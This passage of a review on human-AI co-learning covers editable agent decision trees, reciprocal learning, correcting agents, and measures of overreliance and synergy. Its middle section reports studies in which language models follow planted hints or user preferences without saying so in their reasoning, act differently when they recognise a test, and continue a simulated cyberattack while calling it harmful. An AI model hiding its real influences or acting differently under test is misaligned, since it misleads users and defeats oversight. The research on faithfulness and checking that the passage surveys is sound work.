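| Group | What the person saw | What happened to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Edited tree | The tree, in an editor | The person could rewrite it |
| Retrained tree | The updated tree | It trained for five minutes with a model of the person's recent play |
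| Visible tree | The tree | Nothing |
| Hidden tree | A pause screen | Nothing |
| Hidden network | A pause screen | Nothing |

The hidden network had practised with a varied population of partners and played better than the trees from the start. With the artificial partners from training, it averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the trees averaged 315 and 171.

In the first kitchen, a barrier forces the players to pass things to each other. Teams with the network had higher best scores than all four groups with trees, and no group improved significantly over the rounds. But several people who edited their trees beat the network group's best scores in rounds three and four.

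Players in the second kitchen can work separately, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more and are easier to make when players share ingredients. Here, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only read it (p < 0.05) and did not differ significantly from the network group. People who could only read the tree did not score measurably higher than those who never saw it. This is the most direct evidence that letting people correct the agent through its explanation matters, although a modest benefit from reading could easily go undetected in groups of ten, and there isn't much to learn from a tree with three endpoints.

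In the second kitchen, only the edited and retrained groups improved significantly over the rounds (p < 0.01 for both). So improvement may depend on the agent changing, whether the person or the agent makes the change. People found teamwork more fluent with the tree they edited than with the one that retrained itself (p < 0.01), perhaps because they had chosen the changes.

Editing also has drawbacks. People who already knew decision trees improved more, even in a sample of mostly young people, many of them engineering students. Participants rated the editor's usability 58 on average, with some ratings above 75 and others below 35. In the second kitchen, no group came close to the 408 points that a simple hand-written strategy for sharing ingredients earns. Paleja and colleagues suggest that plain language might be easier to use than a tree.

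Whether this counts as co-learning is debatable. The edited agent learned nothing by itself, because the person programmed it. The retrained agent learned from the person's play, but the person couldn't reject or amend what it had learned. A sixth group in which the agent proposed a change and the person revised it would have been closer to co-learning.

### Experts and a classifier that learn from each other

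Reciprocal human-machine learning aims for both the person and the machine to learn. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023), by Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues, describes Fusion, a system in which experts and a machine-learning model classify text messages together. They repeatedly exchange feedback on the classifications, and each side then adjusts its own representation of the task. The researchers developed Fusion with experts who study online forums about drug trafficking and hacking, then ran two experiments that followed both sides over eight learning cycles.

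Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues report in *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that experts improved the model's classifications over time, while both the experts and the model developed their knowledge of the categories. They also found it difficult to capture and represent the knowledge that the two had gained jointly.

*Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what the people learned. Two cybersecurity experts used the method to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum, looking for professional hackers among the amateurs. Detection became more accurate. The experts also drew concept maps, diagrams of ideas and the links between them, which showed a growing understanding of the threat. The maps defined the threat by the hackers' capabilities, intentions and behaviour.

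This is better evidence of two-sided learning than a rise in the team's score, because the researchers looked at each partner separately. But experts who read thousands of hackers' messages would probably refine their ideas even without a machine's help. To find out what the exchange added, researchers would need to compare the experts in the study with others who read the same messages alone.

Reciprocal learning is also different from supervision. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points out that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. An expert who corrects labels improves the next version of the model, but may do nothing about a harmful decision the current version has already made.

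### Correcting what the agent believes about the person

People's reasoning is also opaque to agents. An agent can see that its partner walked past a victim, but not whether the partner missed the victim or decided to come back later. Only 10 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review modelled uncertainty about the person.

Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, give an agent a simulation of its partner's memory. They built it for a rescue game in Minecraft, where critical victims are worth more points but take longer to treat and die halfway through. A player can treat everyone on the way or go to the critical victims first. The model predicts this choice in four steps:

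1. It stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result. Here the situation is the number of critical and other victims in the room, and the result is the points gained and the time taken.
2. It gives more weight to experiences that are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation.
3. It averages the results for each action using these weights, and predicts the action with the most points per minute.
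4. After the person acts, it replaces its own choice and result in memory with theirs, so the next prediction draws on what that person has been through.

Suppose a player has twice gone to the critical victims first in similar rooms, earning 40 points in 50 seconds one time and 20 points in 80 seconds the other. The player has also treated everyone once, earning 30 points in 60 seconds. The model gives each experience a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its age, so an experience from one minute ago counts twice as much as one from four minutes ago. If the good result came one minute ago and the poor one four minutes ago, going to the critical victims first averages 33.3 points in 60 seconds. This beats the 30 points a minute from treating everyone, so the model predicts that the player will go to the critical victims first. If the order is reversed, the average is 26.7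 points in 70 seconds, or about 23 points a minute, and the model predicts that the player will treat everyone.

Lebiere and colleagues stress that such a model can explain its predictions and needs little data about each person. An agent using it could display "I expect you to treat the critical victims first, because that worked a minute ago." The player could reply that a teammate has just offered to take those victims. The model would not otherwise account for the offer, because it uses only the number of victims in the room.

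Showing people the agent's inference is not enough by itself. In the tool-fetching experiment by Amitai and colleagues, seeing the agent's guesses made almost no difference to the number of moves. People could influence a guess only by how they walked, so a button for rejecting wrong guesses might have been more useful.

Robots can also ask about what they don't know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that tells people which features of a task it is unsure about, such as how far to stay from a laptop, so that they can demonstrate the right behaviour without having to diagnose the problem from a failed attempt. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learns to carry coffee by asking people which of two movements they prefer. If it doesn't know how much distance from the laptop matters, it learns most from two movements that differ mainly in that distance. It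 can also explain why it is asking, so that people pay attention to that difference and not to the angle of the mug. In the user study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of features it still had to learn about, which a robot at work would have to discover for itself.

### When the correction is wrong

Explanatory interactive learning assumes the person knows the right reason, but Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even scientific experts sometimes don't. Suppose the person in the two-feature example marks the spots by mistake. The two weights swap, and the model scores a spotted leaf on clean agar at 0.01 instead of 0.98. It still scores the training leaves at 0.99, so nothing in the original data would reveal the error.

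*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) tested several correction methods with incomplete and arbitrary marks. Most still worked well, but one did no better than random guessing. Someone who marks the same wrong feature every time because of a mistaken belief may do more damage than someone who makes random mistakes.

According to *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024), a company that keeps retraining a model on people's corrections may see performance steadily improve or steadily decline, and can't tell which without measuring the truth independently. A designer should therefore set aside some cases with verified answers, including cases where the usual clues conflict, and test every new version on them.

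### When a correction has side effects

A correct change can also damage behaviour that the person never looked at, because the same weights in a neural network contribute to many decisions. Schramowski and colleagues corrected a network that recognised horses by a text label in the corner of the photographs, and its accuracy across five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%. Some of this drop may reflect the loss of a useful shortcut, but a designer would have to check whether the correction also damaged other behaviour.

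A tree makes the side effects easier to find. Thirteen yes-or-no facts allow 8,192 combinations, which a computer can check in a moment. If a tree asks only one question, changing one of its two endpoints affects 4,096 combinations, half of the total. In a full tree with four levels of questions, changing one endpoint affects 512. A very simple tree is therefore hard to correct precisely, even though it is easy to read. Paleja and colleagues suggest using verification software or a simulation to show people the consequences of an edit before the next round.

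### Keeping up with a corrected agent

Every correction also updates the agent, so it can invalidate what the person has learned about it, just as a developer's update can. The person at least knows what changed if they edited a tree themselves, but not if they marked a feature for retraining.

People are poor judges of whether their corrections worked. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review the output of a system that found objects in images. Its accuracy never changed, but participants thought it was getting worse. Those who corrected the outlines around objects trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who only said whether it was right. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. In a partly subjective task, choosing the words that best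 identify a text's topic, people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was again constant. Designers should therefore show people measured results, along with examples of what the agent did before and after the correction.

Correcting the agent less often would also give people time to learn its new behaviour. *What It Takes to Control AI by Design* proposes that a human-AI system should alternate between a stable mode and an adaptive one, and that people should keep learning as the machine does. For a warehouse robot, this could mean collecting corrections during a shift, testing them together overnight, and letting the person who works with it try the new version in a few staged situations before work starts.

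## Judging what language-model agents say about their own decisions

A person working with a language-model agent can ask it to explain an action. The agent replies in fluent English and can answer follow-up questions, which a decision tree or a highlighted image can't do. But the agent generates its explanation the way it generates all its other text, and the explanation may not describe what produced the action.

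A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, then picking one and adding it to the text. It repeats this until the text is finished. An agent built on such a model acts by writing commands in the same way, and other software carries them out. If someone then asks why it gave a command, the model processes the record so far, including the command, and writes a plausible continuation. No step checks the stated reason against the calculations that produced the command. By contrast, the status messages in the Overcooked-AI kitchen named the subtask that was directing the agent at that moment.

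Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is more promising than a reason given afterwards, because the model takes the reasoning as input when it acts, so the reasoning can affect the action. But the instructions, the files and the user's remarks are also input, and any of them can affect the action without appearing in the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

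Researchers look for such omissions with a hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused the switch.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

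One test of a model's stated reasoning measures how often it acknowledges a hint that changed the model's answer. If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 40, the model scores 40%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

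Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints swayed 10,276 answers. The share of these answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user had the second-lowest acknowledgement rate, at 53.9%. Failing to acknowledge these hints is worrying in a partner, because a person may take the agent's agreement as independent support for their own view.

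It also matters which text the person reads, because someone who sees only the final answer will miss most acknowledgements of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may also just be shorter and leave more out.

The scores are less exact than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Part of the difficulty, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is that nobody can directly observe a model's true reasons and compare them with its stated ones. The thesis also found that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness does not reliably improve its results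 on others. A model that admits to using a planted hint may still omit influences that researchers did not introduce.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model has to work something out to use a hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared two kinds of hint in a replication across eleven models. The simple hint gave the answer in a tag hidden in the prompt. The complex hint required a calculation whose result stood for a letter (0 for A, 1 for B and so on). The researchers used questions that each model could answer unaided, so that it would not follow a hint merely because it was stuck. A model can copy a letter without comment, but it usually has to write out a calculation, where a reader can see it. By the same logic, an agent's written reasoning about a route with a dozen constraints probably deserves more trust than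 its one-line reason for preferring a supplier.

### Preferences the agent finds in a file

Agents also read emails, notes and web pages through tools such as a search function. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' reasoning mentions what they find there as openly as what is in the user's message. In one scenario, a user wants help with a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue shows whether the user leans liberal or conservative. The cue is either in the user's message or in a file that a tool returns. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

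Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention of the cue. The reasoning has to record the decision to tailor the answer to it. They calculate how often a model tailors its answer silently as

U = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. Suppose half of all answers follow the preference. If the reasoning records the decision in 80% of these, silent tailoring affects 10% of all answers. If it does so in only 30%, the figure is 35%.

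All 15 open-weight models tested recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same wording appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. The 11 models tested separately on interpreting the cues were able to do so. When asked only which side a cue pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time.

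Asking the models to be open had limited effect. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between cues in the user's message and cues from the tool in seven models. With Qwen 3.5, one of the eight model families tested, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring rose for message cues rather than because it fell for tool cues. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

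These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. An answer can match the user's preference by coincidence, although Gema and colleagues limited this by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. The scoring was also done by a language model. A second scoring model rated every tested model higher for recording its decisions, but the overall pattern was the same.

The result complicates co-learning because a good partner is supposed to pick up preferences from past work. Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent whether to keep using a supplier, and the agent has read notes showing that the manager likes that supplier. If the agent says yes, it may only be repeating the manager's opinion. The manager can't tell that the agent has adapted to them, and may come to believe something false about the supplier.

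The problem also grows with the length of the task, because an influence the agent doesn't mention at the first step can shape every later one. Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, point out that most methods for interpreting models assume a single input and output, whereas an agent's decisions build on one another.

### Messages in a busy kitchen

An agent's answers to questions may also be a poor guide to how it acts during a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reported in October that an Anthropic model often continued a simulated cyberattack even when it stated, in answer to a separate question, that the attack would harm real people.

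People who share a task with an agent can watch what it does as well as read its messages. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how much people use each. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others want, believe and intend, and it is mutual when both partners do this about each other. A person and an agent based on GPT-4o mini made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen in a real-time version of Overcooked. The analysis covers 68 people in four groups. Both partners could send messages in one group, only one partner could in two groups, and neither could in the fourth.

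The language model was too slow to choose every movement, so Zhang and colleagues divided up the work:

- Ordinary code followed preset rules and moved the agent around the kitchen.
- The language model regularly revised the agent's plans, for example by telling it to put out a fire.
- Every 75 time steps, it could also write a short account of the person's habits, which fed into the plans.
- A separate request to the language model produced messages of fewer than ten words, such as "I will prepare the LettuceBurger".

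Everyone played three rounds with an agent that wrote accounts of their habits and three with one that didn't. These are the averages of each person's best score:

| Who could send messages | Agent without an account of the person | Agent with an account of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Communication had a statistically significant effect on the score. Teams without messages did best, scoring about 15 points (the value of one lettuce burger) more than teams that could send messages in both directions. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game and complained that sending them added to their work. Most who could receive messages found them hard to follow and watched what the agent did instead, but some who read them found them useful for avoiding duplicate work.

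The account of the person's habits did not significantly change the score, although it had helped when the agent played with a simple program (136 points with it, 116 without). People didn't know which agent had the account, but they still felt that agent understood them better (p < 0.001). When asked how they judged this, they mostly cited how well the agent coordinated with them, for example by not repeating a job they were already doing.

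People in this kitchen judged the agent mainly by what it did. That was sensible, because its messages and plans came from separate requests and didn't have to agree. Lack of time is enough to explain why people ignored the messages. The experiment doesn't show that they did so because the messages were unreliable, since Zhang and colleagues measured scores, failures, contributions and the number of messages people sent, but not how often the agent's messages matched its actions.

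### Explanations in a quiz tournament

People have more time to weigh an agent's reasons when the task pauses for their decision. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents played 24 games. Other contestants had built the agents from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team had up to three people and picked two agents, which it knew only by nicknames. It had to make two kinds of decision:

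- **Whether to let an agent act alone.** In the first part of each cycle, anyone could buzz in as soon as they knew the answer, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. A team could mute an agent to stop it from buzzing.
- **Whether to adopt an agent's answer.** In the second part, the people agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw each agent's answer, its confidence and a written explanation, and chose a final answer together.

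Teams decided whether to mute an agent mainly by its recent accuracy. They also muted agents up to 30% more on topics that are hard for AI, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, though 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have. The players had learned from the agents' records when to delegate, without needing an account of how the agents worked.

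When teams revised an answer, an observer noted from video which reason they gave:

| Reason for the revision | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| The AI agents agreed | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
| An agent's explanation | 4.4% |
| An agent's confidence | 2.2% |
| An agent's reputation | 2.0% |
| No clear reason | 1.5% |

Explanations appear to have had little influence, but the table may understate it because it counts only what players said aloud. Players can leave out things that influenced them, just as models can in a chain of thought. Other parts of the analysis suggest that explanations mattered more. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, players had the same answer as an agent with 95% confidence, but switched to the correct answer given by an agent with 80% confidence. One of them explained,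 "I trust [System 1's] citation more."

This kind of explanation can be useful without being faithful. The players could compare the citation with the question, and it supported the answer whether or not the agent had relied on it. This let them check a claim about the task, but not how the agent had reached its answer. To predict where the agent would go wrong next, they would have needed to know what its answers depended on.

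Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both players' choices and correct answers. Training agents to win people's trust might therefore lead them to quote more without making their answers more accurate.

The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the people's first answers and 59.4% for an agent picked at random. When the two agents disagreed, the share of times teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Only the people were learning from the partnership, and some of the improvement may reflect the questions, since each game had a different theme.

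The study can't show what caused any of these choices, because nobody assigned explanations or confidence levels at random. As Gor and colleagues point out, an agent with high confidence may also write better explanations or be answering easier questions. Explanations that cite clues may be more common when the agent is right, and the players may have switched because they recognised the right answer. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to show different teams the same answer with different explanations. Gor and colleagues also report that revisions based on agreement between agents were always correct, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams sometimes gave up a correct answer when both agents agreed on a wrong one.

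The kitchen and quiz studies had different results on the value of explanations, and neither settles the matter for other partnerships. The two tasks are very different, since the cook has seconds to act and the quiz team stops to deliberate. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types of team and questioned whether findings carry over from one type to another.

### Asking the model to teach

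The people in these studies had to make what they could of whatever the agent offered. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model should instead work at being understood. They define agentic interpretability as a conversation with three features:

1. The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification that the user didn't ask for.
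2. The explanation develops over many turns.
3. The model builds up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user form a better mental model of the model.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positions, the program would set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, explain new ideas in small steps and take questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had no such help. The proposal is close to what advocates of co-learning want, because each partner would learn about the other. Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples but have not yet tested the method.

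The main objection to the conversational approach is that it depends on the model's cooperation. A model trying to mislead its user could use what it knew about them to do so more effectively. Kim and colleagues accept this, and for high-stakes uses such as checking for deception, they recommend methods that examine the model's internal workings. They still think people should develop the conversational approach while most models are cooperative. They also suggest that researchers could alter a model's internal workings while questioning it and see whether its explanations fit the changes, though few users have the access this requires.

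Cooperation may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models do not know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can form sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. A helpful model could therefore teach its user a neat but mistaken account of itself. They suggest that the user pose specific cases and that both partners learn from how the model handles them. They also propose judging the conversation by whether the user can then predict the model's behaviour in new cases, rather than by whether the explanation was satisfying.

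### Checks a user can make

A user can apply the same standard without special access. Suppose the warehouse manager's agent orders parts and explains that it usually chooses supplier B because B delivers faster.

The manager can begin by describing the next 20 orders and asking the agent which supplier it would choose for each. They should do this in a separate conversation, because a prediction that stays in the agent's record can influence the choice it is meant to predict. They also need a baseline for the score. If the agent chooses B for 16 of the 20 orders, someone who always guessed B would get 16 right, so 17 correct predictions would be little evidence that the agent can describe its own behaviour. The manager should then use the agent's stated reason to predict its choices on further orders, to test whether the explanation has taught them anything.

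Next, they can vary the case. If delivery time is the real reason, the agent should choose B less often when B becomes slower and everything else stays the same. The manager should also vary something the agent did not mention, such as a note saying that they like B. The note should go in the file where the agent would normally find it, since Gema and colleagues' results suggest that information there is most likely to influence the agent without being mentioned. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares pairs of questions that differ by one cue, and allows for the cue to draw the model towards an answer, push it away or make no difference.

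A single pair of orders isn't enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose the agent chooses B in nine of ten trials with the note and three of ten without it. If the note had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about 2% of the time, so the note probably matters, whatever the agent says about delivery times.

The manager should also compare the agent's statements with its actions, using the log of commands rather than the agent's own summary. Suppose the agent wrote "I'll check the stock first" before 50 orders and checked in 45 of them, but also checked in nine of the ten orders where it wrote nothing. The rate is 90% either way, so the manager can't use the statement to predict whether the agent will check. The same was true of the promises to follow company policy, which came before both violations and compliance. Even if all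 50 statements matched the actions, the true rate of mismatches could still be as high as about 6%.

Finally, the manager needs to repeat all these checks after each model update. The acknowledgement rates that Young measured differed by 50 percentage points between models, so a good record with one model is little evidence of how its replacement will do. The manager can compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of test orders, adding a few new ones each time. The checks also need repeating when the instructions or tools change, because the same model can acknowledge what it reads in a message but not what it reads in a file.

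The test orders should look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In Gema and colleagues' experiment, most models' reasoning rarely showed signs of recognising a test, but one model's did in 14.1% of cases when the user's message stated the preference outright. The manager should therefore also check a random sample of real orders.

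## Testing whether explanations helped the partners learn

When a designer tests whether an agent's explanations worked, the answer depends on what the designer measures. People may like an agent more because it explains itself, yet predict its behaviour no better. Studies of explanation measure at least five outcomes, and good results on one are often taken as evidence of another.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could be wrong despite a good result |
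|---|---|---|
| Liking or trusting the agent | Ratings | The agent doesn't deserve the trust |
| Feeling that one understands it | Ratings | The person's mental model is wrong |
| Predicting it correctly | Guesses about what it will do in new cases | The predictions don't help with the task |
| Relying on it appropriately | How often the person accepts its right and its wrong recommendations | The person spots a mistake but doesn't know the right answer |
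| Performing better together | Results, compared with each partner working alone | The person has learned nothing and just accepts everything |

Explanations seem to increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But people's ratings predict their behavior poorly. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Higher ratings can even accompany overreliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people accepted more of an AI's mistakes partly because they felt they understood and trusted it more.

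A prediction test is harder to pass just by feeling confident. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people saw an AI's confidence in each of 50 answers and guessed whether the answer was right. The AI was right half the time, so always guessing "right" would score about 50%, and a higher score had to come from learning. But correct predictions don't guarantee better teamwork. In the first rescue experiment with learning design patterns, people understood the robot better but the team did no better.

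### Gain and synergy

To judge a team's performance, researchers need to know how well each partner does alone. If H is the person's score, A the AI's and T the team's, then

gain over the person = T − H

synergy = T − (the higher of H and A)

Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right, an AI gets 80%, and together they get 77%. The person gains 7 points from the AI, but the synergy is −3, because the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe two real cases from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues:

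| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 80% | 77% | +7 | −3 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The team with the larger gain has the worse synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

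Synergy is a less useful measure when neither partner can do the task alone. If only the robot can clear rubble and only the person can treat the wounded, each scores close to zero alone, and almost any teamwork counts as synergy. In such cases, researchers can instead compare the pair's results with its own earlier results or with those of a new pair on the same task.

### How better results can hide worse judgement

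The team's score doesn't show whether the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone who accepts everything an accurate system suggests may do well, but is only complying with it. Researchers therefore count responses to right and wrong recommendations separately. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts.

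The team that scored 77% might have reached that figure like this, in 100 yes-or-no cases:

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 72 | 15 |
| Person rejects | 8 | 5 |

The person accepts 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so overreliance is 75%. They catch five of the AI's mistakes but reject eight of its right answers, which is why the team scores three points less than the AI alone.

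If the AI adds explanations so persuasive that the person accepts all its answers, the team's score rises from 77% to 80%. Measuring only performance would suggest that the explanations helped, but overreliance has risen to 100% and the person no longer contributes anything. To beat the AI in a task like this, the person has to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones.

### When explanations persuade instead of inform

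Experimenters can make this problem easier to see by choosing an AI about as accurate as its users, so that users gain little by accepting everything it suggests. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an AI called Marvin, the same name as the AI in the assembly-line game, helped people with three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. After each item, participants learned whether their answer was right.

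Some people worked alone, others saw Marvin's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation either highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and Marvin got 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence got 89%, 5 points more than Marvin alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer got 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = .24). Explanations did not significantly improve results in the other two tasks either.

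The averages hide the fact that, on the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations tended to help when Marvin was right and hurt when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which added an argument for a second answer when Marvin's confidence was low. People then agreed with Marvin less often, but their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because doubting its recommendation didn't tell them which answer was right.

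The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the recommendation raised accuracy by 5% when Marvin was wrong. Most people could get these cases right alone, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from Marvin's obvious mistakes to rely on it less. If so, they resisted a persuasive explanation because they could recognise the mistake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of when explanations reduce overreliance. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it is much easier to check than the problem is to solve. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people may skip it and accept the AI's answer.

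They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its route through the maze, and when it was wrong, the route went through a wall. The effect depended on the cost of checking:

- **Size of the maze.** The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance.
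- **Form of the explanation.** A written list of steps, such as "left, up, right", gave the same information but took longer to follow. People overrelied more with the list than with the highlighted route, and about as much as with no explanation.
- **Visibility of the mistake.** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People overrelied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

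A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can check it. If the route never crosses a wall, it proves that the exit is right, whereas highlighting words in a review doesn't prove that the AI judged the review correctly. The maze results show that people will use an explanation to catch mistakes if it is easy to check, but many explanations of a policy are not. The experiments also tested whether people caught mistakes while the route was in front of them, not whether they learned where the AI tended to fail.

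More recent work shows that people readily treat extra information as reassurance. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. People still accepted its advice more often when they saw the two agree, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved people's accuracy by getting them to accept more correct advice, but did not help them reject wrong advice.

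### What the combined studies show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a synergy of −3 points gives a g of about −0.3.

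On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison, which measures synergy, averaged 0.46 when the person was better alone and −0.54 when the AI was. The AI's explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them.

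In *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update covering newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, most of them not in the earlier analysis. They again found a gain over the person (0.53) but negative synergy (−0.35). This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over the person (p = 0.002). But the update doesn't report a matching link with synergy, and explanations could increase the gain just by persuading people to accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most of the studies couldn't have detected synergy.

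*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the disappointing results of the 2024 analysis. Its review of the same 74 studies found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback, which means showing people the correct answer after each decision or at intervals.

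An example shows why explanations might need feedback. Suppose the warehouse robot's recommendations are right 80% of the time overall. Its explanation cites the shelf label in three-quarters of cases, where the recommendations are right 90% of the time, and the aisle in the rest, where they are right 50% of the time. The person is right 70% of the time in either case.

With explanations but no feedback, the person sees that some explanations cite the aisle but can't tell that the robot is wrong more often in those cases. With feedback but no explanations, they see that the robot is wrong one time in five but not when to expect it. With both, they can learn to accept the recommendations that cite the shelf label and use their own judgement for the rest. The team is then right in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85% of cases, for a synergy of 5 points. This takes practice, because the robot would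 cite the aisle in only seven or eight of 30 cases.

The re-analysis fits this account. It gives these estimates of synergy:

| Studies | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

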